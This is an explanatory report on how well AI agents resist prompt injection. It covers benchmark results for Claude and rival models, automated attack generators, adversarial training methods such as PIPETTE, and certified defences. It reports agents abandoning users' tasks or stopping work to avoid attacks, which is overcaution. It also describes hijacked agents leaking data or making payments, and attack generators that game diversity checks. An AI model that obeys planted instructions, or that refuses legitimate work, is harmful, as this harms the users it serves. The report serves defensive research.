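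Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, reports results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark contains 1,130 prompt injections that people wrote against leading models in a public competition, selected because they worked well across models. They cover 28 scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or making a payment. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For Opus 4.8, released two months earlier, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%.

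Models from other companies did much worse. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best of them, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic's models had no added safeguards in this test, while the others ran on their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would favour Anthropic's competitors. The comparison includes neither the GPT-6 family nor Gemini 4, so it doesn't rank the current leading models.

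By September, the benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. On this larger set, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with 15, about twice the July rates. For Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, the rates were 0.1% and 1.0%. Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. For most of the others, that rate was between 24% and 53%.

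Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Smaller models are improving too, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), a report on Claude Haiku 5.5.

The benchmark's designers can only test against attacks that people have already found. They chose ones that worked on many models, which probably makes the attacks harder to resist than a random sample. But people wrote these attacks against other models, and Anthropic notes that models do worse against attacks designed for them. Anthropic therefore excluded any model that the competitors had targeted from the September results.

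### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance of success $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. For 15 attempts against Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the July figures give

$$1-0.998^{15} \approx 3.0\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.995^{15} \approx 7.2\%$$

The observed rates were lower, at 2.0% and 5.5%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap. Even if the true rate for one attempt against Opus 5 were 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, independent attempts would still give 2.2%.

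The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario $i$, let $\bar p$ be the average of these chances, and let $N$ be the number of scenarios. If attempts within a scenario are independent, the average chance of at least one success is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

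The two sides are equal only if $k = 1$ or every scenario is equally vulnerable. Otherwise, many of the extra attempts go to scenarios where the attack has almost no chance or has already succeeded.

Suppose that no attack could succeed in 27 of the 28 scenarios. For the average success rate per attempt to be 0.2%, attempts in the remaining scenario would have to succeed 5.6% of the time. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts there succeeded would be about 58%. Averaged over all 28 scenarios, that is 2.1%, close to the 2.0% that Gray Swan observed. The real pattern need not be so extreme, since differences between individual attacks could have a similar effect.

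An older model shows the effect much more strongly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the rates would have been 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. Instead, the model resisted all 100 attempts in more than a third of cases.

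Too few attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded to tell whether repeated attempts are independent. Only five of its 7,124 test runs (0.07%) ended in a successful attack. If attempts were independent, 1.05% of attacks would succeed within 15 tries at that rate, which almost exactly matches the 1.0% observed. But a few more successes in one scenario could have produced a very different pattern.

Anthropic defines the 15-attempt figure as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack within 15 attempts, but all the attacks come from a fixed collection, so the attacker doesn't learn from failures. A real attacker who learned from them could have a better chance on the fifteenth attempt than on the first, and might succeed more often than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

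### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic also tests its models against stronger attackers in three types of work. In coding tasks, the agent reads and edits software. In computer use, it works from images of the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. In browsing, it visits web pages. The table gives the July results for models that reason in writing before they act. A scenario counts as breached if at least one attempt succeeded.

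| Work | Model | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios breached | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
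| Browsing | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browsing | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 was far more resistant than Opus 4.8 in all three. In the computer-use test, the attacker had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, so an attacker who knew to target it would need about 13 attempts on average to succeed.

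The table can't show which type of work is the most dangerous, because the tests used different attackers, numbers of attempts and safeguards. For coding and computer use, Shade, an automatic system from Gray Swan, had 200 attempts per scenario. For browsing, professional testers wrote the attacks, with 10 attempts per scenario. The safeguards for coding and computer use were probes, which check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The safeguards for browsing also included a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

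The order can even reverse when the attacker changes. On the September version of the fixed benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 that were allowed 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and never in other tool use. But Gray Swan had also trained a stronger version of Shade for coding, which succeeded far more often. The next table compares it with the earlier version, again for models that reason before acting.

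| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Against Opus 5, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, even with the probes on. Gray Swan had trained it on the same 40 scenarios, and Anthropic regards this as a stress test that gives the attacker more help than a real attacker would have. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and they risk detection with every attempt. But Gray Swan trained the earlier version of Shade on older Claude models and ran it unchanged on new ones. If the stronger version was trained the same way, an attacker who could practise on the newest model might do even better.

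Much of the damage to Fable 5.1 came from an unrelated safety measure, a classifier that sends a request to the older Opus 4.8 when it detects a possible cyberattack. In the test with the stronger attacker, the classifier sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were on those requests, and none were on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the attacks Fable 5.1 faced may have been easier, since the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking.

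The same measure probably explains why the earlier attacker's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. The September test was the first to include these transfers, and Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid responses. A company that tests only its newest model can therefore report a much lower attack success rate than its customers would experience. But transfers are not the only weakness. Sonnet 5 had no transfers in the test with the earlier attacker, yet the stronger attacker still succeeded against it in about a fifth of attempts.

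### Whether prompt injection can be solved

Opus 5's zero in the browsing test raised hopes of a solution to browser-based prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the result a big deal because OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved.

The zero is less conclusive than it sounds. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had already succeeded only 0.08% of the time with the same safeguards, compared with almost a third of the time without them, so the safeguards accounted for most of the protection. According to Anthropic's September card, the testers had developed their browsing attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and Anthropic then applied them to newer ones. The result therefore doesn't show how well the safeguards would resist attackers who had practised against them, and a zero in a limited number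 of trials doesn't rule out a small risk.

Earlier low attack success rates didn't last once the tests changed. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but in computer use an attacker given 200 attempts broke through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By July, the coding attacker then in use succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against the newer Opus 4.8. Anthropic also had to retire one Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored close to perfect for several releases. Researchers replace each test with a harder one as models master it, so scores from different tests can't be meaningfully plotted as one trend.

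Newer models still do better on any one test. On the same attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and on the larger set it fell from 4.8% to 1.0% between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Most criminals probably reuse published attacks, which now succeed far less often.

An attack that rarely succeeds can still matter if it reaches many agents. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. In earlier tests of Anthropic's browser extension, an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described as a meaningful risk. At that rate, if 10,000 agents read a planted message, the attacker would control about 100 of them.

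OpenAI's pessimism is consistent with the falling rates, which measure resistance to known attacks. A full solution would also have to stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet. None of these results proves that such a solution is impossible. But as long as instructions and data share one stream of text, a model has to distinguish the sentences it should follow from the rest, and the results from the stronger version of Shade show how often this can still fail. A shop whose refund agent reads text from outsiders should expect most copied attacks to fail, but should have a plan in case one succeeds.

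## Training agents against attacks

A developer can reduce the number of planted instructions its model follows by attacking the model, collecting the attacks that succeed and training the model to resist them.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, written $\theta$, to lower its average loss $L$, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim of adversarial training as lowering the worst loss an attacker can cause:

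$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in U(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here $U(x)$ is again the set of changes that the threat model permits. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the version of the input that the model handles worst, and the trainer solves the outer one by finding weights that do well even on that version. In practice, trainers approximate the inner maximum with the strongest attack they have, so the model may still fail against a stronger one.

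Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained language models that classify text, such as spam filters, against attacks. In each round, they searched for short strings of tokens that, when added to the end of a text, made the current model misclassify it. They added 200 of these attacked texts to a pool, trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered texts, and then attacked the updated model. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

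The resistance carried over only to similar attacks. Models trained against one method also resisted a weaker method of a different design. When the attacker moved the added string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their resistance and smaller ones kept less. No model reliably resisted a string placed at the start. This is discouraging for an agent that reads delivery records, because an outsider may be able to put an instruction anywhere in a comment.

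Nobody can list in advance all the texts an attacker might write, as Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. Developers therefore train agents against known attacks, and attackers look for new ones.

### The cost in clean performance

A model that learns to resist attacks may become worse at ordinary work. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for some kinds of data. To adapt the paper's example, suppose a fraud filter can use an order record that points to the right decision 95% of the time and that customers cannot alter. It can also use hundreds of small habits of wording, which are each nearly useless alone but almost always right together, and a fraudster can imitate all of them.

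On honest data, the record and the wording conflict in about 5% of requests, and the wording is right. A filter with 99% accuracy makes mistakes on only 1% of requests, so it can side with the record in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, the wording always points the wrong way, and it conflicts with the record in 95% of requests. The filter is now right only when it sides with the record, so its accuracy is at most

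$$0.95 \times \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 0.19$$

For a filter with 96% clean accuracy, the limit on accuracy under attack rises to 76%. A filter that ignores wording gets 95% with or without an attack. Lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% can therefore raise accuracy under attack from at most 19% to 95%.

The proof depends on data for which no filter can be both nearly perfect and robust. Many real tasks may not be like this, since people can usually recognise a false claim however it is worded. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that adversarial training can raise the error on unaltered inputs even when a perfect and robust solution exists. In that case, a better training method can help. The paper's method, which also learns from unlabelled examples, reduced errors on both altered and unaltered CIFAR-10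 pictures.

Adversarial training does not always reduce performance on clean inputs. The classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained usually performed as well on them as before, or better. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training even helped on clean pictures when they had few training examples, although the benefit disappeared as they added more.

### A larger haul and a weaker agent

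Training an agent against prompt injection takes thousands of successful attacks, which developers generate automatically. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a generator that finds more attacks also produces a safer agent. It compared two published generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each is a language model that is rewarded whenever its planted text gets an agent to carry out the attacker's task.

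PISmith produced 7,132 successful attacks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, covering 68.75% of 560 training tasks. RL-Hammer produced 4,282, covering 33.39% of the tasks. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model on each set of attacks by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

They tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo against one static attack and two adaptive ones, none of which they had used in training. The adaptive attackers rewrote their text up to about 250 times per task. The most successful of the three attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

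These percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks. If the two copies were equally vulnerable, a gap of at least eight tasks would occur by chance about one time in ten. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four cases, but apart from the first gap of eight tasks, the differences were only one or two tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a larger collection does harm, but it gives good reason to doubt a developer who cites the number of attacks used in training as evidence of safety.

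He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can get its reward by reusing that trick on every task. Both generators have checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it passed their checks by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of a few strategies may learn to resist only those strategies.

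### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE's own generator earns an extra reward for a successful attack that uses a new strategy. A language model first describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The software turns these descriptions into lists of numbers and looks for a small set of components that can be combined to approximate them all. This set serves as a dictionary of known strategies. For each new attack, another model rates how fully the dictionary explains it, on a scale that the researchers convert to a score $e$ between 0 and 1. The extra reward is

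$$r = s\,(1 - e)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful rewording with a score of 0.9 earns 0.1, while a successful attack with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. The software rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals but keeps the old strategies, so the generator cannot profit by returning to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) had described a similar reward in June.

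The next table shows how often the most successful of the three unseen attacks hijacked agents trained on each collection. In imitation training, the agent learns to copy the actions the original model took when not under attack.

| Model | Training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
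| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's attack collections produced the most robust agent in all four cases, although they were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B. A large collection can therefore still produce a robust agent if its attacks are varied enough.

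The researchers also measured how well each dictionary explained a separate set of attacks. For Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.20 for RL-Hammer and reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE. That supports their explanation, but they haven't checked the scoring model against human judgement. The collections also differed in size and in how the researchers sampled them, so variety may not be the only cause of the difference in scores.

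### Resisting the attack and finishing the task

Imitation training made the agents in the table harder to hijack but worse at their tasks. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% of 97 clean AgentDojo tasks before training, 15.5% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, and 29.9% after imitation training on PIPETTE's. The agent may have learned to stop whenever a tool returned something that sounded like a command. Reinforcement learning usually lowered task completion less, but it gave the agent a single score for a whole task, so an agent that ignored the attack and then gave up scored zero, the same as one that obeyed the attacker.

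The second half of PIPETTE addresses this by giving feedback on each token. During training, the developer knows which text is the attack, so the software can calculate how probable each token of the agent's output would be if the agent had been told to ignore that text, and how probable if told to obey it. The software rewards tokens that are more probable under the instruction to ignore the attack. The agent also learns to check, before acting, whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request.

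With both halves used together, static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.48% of the time against Qwen3-4B, down from 33.29%, and 0.43% against Llama 3.1 8B, down from 13.48%. Without attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of tasks, compared with 61.9% before training. The gain is only three tasks out of 97, so the safer conclusion is that training did no visible harm.

The next table gives results for the stronger of the two adaptive attacks, which evolves a population of attack texts. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier training methods. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to give the user's instructions priority, so "untrained" here means without further training.

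| Model | Added training | Attack succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 17.5% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 17.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 30.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 70.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 30.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
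| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 92.5% | 85.0% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 10.0% | 82.5% | 49.5% |

The attacked runs cover the 40 selected tasks, while the clean runs cover all 97, which is why GPT-OSS-20B could do better under attack than without it.

Each of these three measures can be misleading on its own. An untrained Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task in 97.5% of attacked runs, but in at least 27 of the 40 runs it also did what the attacker wanted. A user who received the finished work might not notice the attack. The most useful number is the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's task and refuses the attacker's. The table doesn't give it, but the two rates under attack limit it to 27.5–30% for the untrained model, 62.5–70% with SecOPD and 85–90% with PIPETTE.

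An agent can also get a low attack success rate by abandoning the user's task. PromptGuard, a filter that discards any tool output it flags, cut the success rate of one static attack on Qwen3-4B from 46.2% to 0.2%. But the agent then completed only 16.2% of users' tasks, about half as many as with no defence. If the refund agent stopped work whenever a delivery comment looked suspicious, a vandal could block legitimate refunds by writing suspicious comments.

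An agent sometimes has a low attack success rate only because it fails to complete its tasks. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models working through a command line and found the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit had cut the model's runs short. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) likewise found that models often escaped attacks in web pages only because they failed to produce usable output. Measuring how well the models perform without attacks would reveal both problems.

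PIPETTE's results come from models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The 40 test tasks are hard cases because the researchers picked ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). With so few tasks, a 5% attack success rate means two were hijacked, and the true rate for tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

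The attacker was also weak, a model with 4 billion parameters. Its highest success rate against Meta-SecAlign was 12.5%. *SecPO* (2026), which combines adversarial training with a new loss function, reports that the strongest of three adaptive attacks succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 13.3% against its own model. The two tests were not identical, but the gap suggests that PIPETTE's figures are not an upper limit on how often attacks can succeed. He and colleagues also ran only one round of attack and training, whereas in Go, new adversaries still found weaknesses after nine rounds.

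### Guarantees that can be proved

Adversarial training can show only that particular attacks failed, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer. The best-known certified defence for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest guarantee possible for this method without further assumptions about the network.

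The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier $f$ on each, and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No change to the picture with a length below $R$ can alter the result, where

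$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose the noise is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies come out as "cat" and 10% as "dog". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$, so $R$ is about 0.64.

The proof shows that, of all classifiers that would answer "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the picture by a distance $d$, even this classifier answers "cat" with probability $\Phi(1.28 - d/0.5)$, which stays above one half until $d$ reaches 0.64.

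A length of 0.64 lets an attacker change one number in the picture by 64% of its range, but allows only small changes if spread over many numbers. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the usual limit in attack tests, gives a length of 1.74. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers within a length of 0.5 for 49% of pictures, using a classifier with 67% clean accuracy. For a length of 3, they could guarantee correct answers for only 12% of pictures, and clean accuracy fell to 44%. The software estimates $p_A$ by running the classifier on many noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which is set in advance.

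One cannot add numerical noise to words, but one could instead delete words at random from each copy of the text and again take a vote. If each word has a 90% chance of deletion, all traces of a three-word change disappear from 73% of the copies, so the original answer could still win. But an attacker who can write a whole comment could plant an instruction of 50 words, which would disappear completely from only 0.5% of the copies, so a guarantee against a few changed words is of little use in that case. The agent would also have to work from a record with nine-tenths of its words missing.

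Tool use adds further difficulties because a classifier picks from a fixed list of answers, whereas an agent can reach the right result through many sequences of tool calls, and each call changes what it reads next. The proof also guarantees only that an answer stays the same, but an agent's answer sometimes has to change with the text, for example when a comment truthfully reports that the parcel never arrived.

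### Larger models

Without special training, larger models are not reliably harder to attack. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned models of many sizes to judge film reviews. The success rate of one attack fell from almost 100% against the smallest model to under 20% against the largest. But on a spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack.

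Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of resistance, though each round took more computing. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing, the attacker gained at every model size tested, but gained less against larger models. If that trend continued, defence would eventually require less computing than attack, but this is an extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at about 12 billion parameters.

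General ability is also a poor predictor of resistance to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 272,000 attempted attacks by 464 people on 13 leading models of late 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher scores on a hard science test were slightly more resistant, but the correlation between score and attack success rate was only −0.31 and could easily be chance. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more.

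Greater ability can help the attacker, because a hijacked agent has to be competent enough to do what the attacker wants. In the command-line tests, Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step and carried it out alongside the user's task. Attacks succeeded 12.6% of the time against the newer GPT-5.4, so training can improve resistance without making the model less capable.

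### More time to think

Letting a model reason for longer helps it resist attacks mainly when the rules are clear. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI gave the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason, without training them on the attacks. In one test, a model had to answer a question from a web page that also contained planted instructions. On this and other tasks with an unambiguous right answer, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning time increased. The rate did not fall in the same way for harmful requests, where attackers could find wordings that the policy did not clearly forbid. Longer reasoning should therefore help the refund agent more with a rule that refunds above $500 need a supervisor than with a rule that allows refunds "in exceptional cases".

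Open models show a similar pattern. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) raised the reasoning limit of QwQ-32B from 100 to 16,000 tokens, and the share of planted instructions the model ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. The prompt explicitly told the model to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning gave it more chance to apply that rule.

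The benefit of longer reasoning can reverse if the reasoning itself can do harm. Wu and colleagues also counted a response as a failure whenever the attacker's content appeared in the reasoning, even if the final answer was safe. By that measure, another model's resistance fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. The measure is strict, but it is relevant to agents that can call tools while reasoning.

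Results for other models are less impressive. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust and that additional reasoning had almost no effect on o3-mini's robustness. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without. One possible explanation, from *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), is that extra thinking helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training, because the attack then looks more like something the model has learned to handle.

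The content of the reasoning also matters. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) found that agents often discuss a planted instruction early in their reasoning but decide only later whether to follow it. In most runs where the agent obeyed the instruction, it had discussed it early, so noticing an attack doesn't guarantee that the agent will resist it. PIPETTE's two checks give the agent something specific to decide. In a test on Qwen3-4B with one static attack, adding the checks to reinforcement learning lowered the attack success rate only from 3.6% to 2.4%, but raised the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 45.5% to 56.9%.

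## Why performance varies by domain and when fine-tuning helps

Developers often build an agent for one kind of work and then use it for another, and the usual advice is to fine-tune it for the new work. The argument behind that advice has four premises:

1. An agent's errors depend on its training data.
2. The domain in which people use the agent differs from that data.
3. Results in one domain therefore do not predict results in another.
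4. The agent therefore needs targeted fine-tuning for each new domain.

The AgentPerturb and Anthropic tests showed that both robustness rankings and attack rates can change with the kind of work. But results sometimes carry over to a new domain almost unchanged, and when they don't, fine-tuning is one of several remedies.

### How much a new domain can cost

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the classical limit on how badly a model can do in a new domain. Let $\epsilon_S(h)$ be the share of inputs that model $h$ gets wrong in the old domain, and $\epsilon_T(h)$ the share it gets wrong in the new one. In the form given by *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), the limit is

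$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \beta$$

The term $d(S,T)$ measures how different the domains are. Two models of the kind under study may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest such difference that any pair can produce. The last term, $\beta$, is the lowest sum of old-domain and new-domain error that any single model could achieve.

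To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model with that lowest total. In the new domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ more often in the new domain than in the old one, where they can disagree only on inputs that at least one of them gets wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Suppose a refund agent trained on clothing requests decides 2% of them wrongly, and the shop starts to sell furniture. The best single model for both domains would get 0.5% wrong in each, so $\beta$ is 1%. The two models whose rate of disagreement differs most between the domains disagree on 3% of clothing requests and 30% of furniture requests, so $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is 27%. The agent's error rate on furniture is then at most 2% + 1% + 27% = 30%.

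The error rate could also be 1%. The bound is an upper limit, so a large difference between domains makes failure possible but not certain. The theory therefore supports a weaker claim than the argument makes, that good results in one domain don't guarantee good results in another. The bound is often too loose to be useful for large neural networks. They are so flexible that two of them could agree on every clothing request and disagree on every furniture request, which would make $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ equal to 100%.

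The unavoidable error is also hard to know in advance, because measuring it usually takes some correct answers from the new domain. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes this point and adds that the error can make a model fail even when the inputs in both domains look the same. Suppose customers may return clothing for 30 days but furniture for only 14, and the agent sees the customer's message but not the product. The right response to a return request after 20 days is then a refund for clothing and a refusal for furniture. According to *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018), when the unavoidable error is too large, a model trained in the old domain can never be approximately correct in the new one. But the shop can remove the problem without any training by showing the agent the product and the policy.

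The bound also assumes that each domain has a fixed mix of inputs. An attacker can change the mix after studying the agent, and an agent's own actions change what it reads next.

### When the network changes

Research on defending computer networks offers some of the clearest tests of robustness, because researchers can change one thing at a time in a simulated network. Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, trained a classifier to detect intrusions. It caught nearly all hostile traffic in the domain it was trained on, but detection collapsed after minor changes, such as a different mix of communication protocols.

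A defending agent also has to respond to what it detects. The CAGE challenges are public competitions for such agents, set in a simulator called CybORG. In CAGE 2, one agent defends a network of 13 machines. It can inspect a machine, remove malicious software, set up decoys or restore a machine from a clean copy. It loses points while the attacker controls machines and whenever it restores one, because restoring interrupts users. A perfect score is 0. The leading entrants used reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves through many practice games. They faced two scripted attackers. BLine heads straight for the most important server, while Meander takes over each part of the network before moving to the next.

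In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) retested their own defender, which had come second, on altered networks. Swapping two servers lowered its total score from −57.1 to −172.3, although the network kept the same shape. Adding new routes for the attacker, which the team considers a more realistic change, made the score only about 25% worse.

The difference comes from the defender's input, a fixed list of bits that each described one property of one particular machine. The defender therefore learned how to protect individual machines rather than types of machine. After the swap, it probably kept setting up decoys that suited the wrong operating system.

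The percentages make this failure look worse than it was because the original score was nearly perfect. A defender that did nothing lost 3,112 points. Wolk and colleagues' defender lost 1.8% of that amount before the swap and 5.5% after it.

A better representation of the network removed most of the weakness. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) described each machine by its properties and connections, and had the defender apply the same calculation to every machine. When they renumbered all the machines, these defenders' scores changed by less than 2%, while the score of a version that still read the machines in a fixed order fell from −57 to −1,951. On the original network, the better of the general defenders scored −60.1, slightly worse than the competition winner's −54.6. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber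 Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) also used one agent, without retraining, to defend parts of a network that differed in shape and size. In these cases, results in one domain did predict results in another, because the agent's input no longer depended on what had changed.

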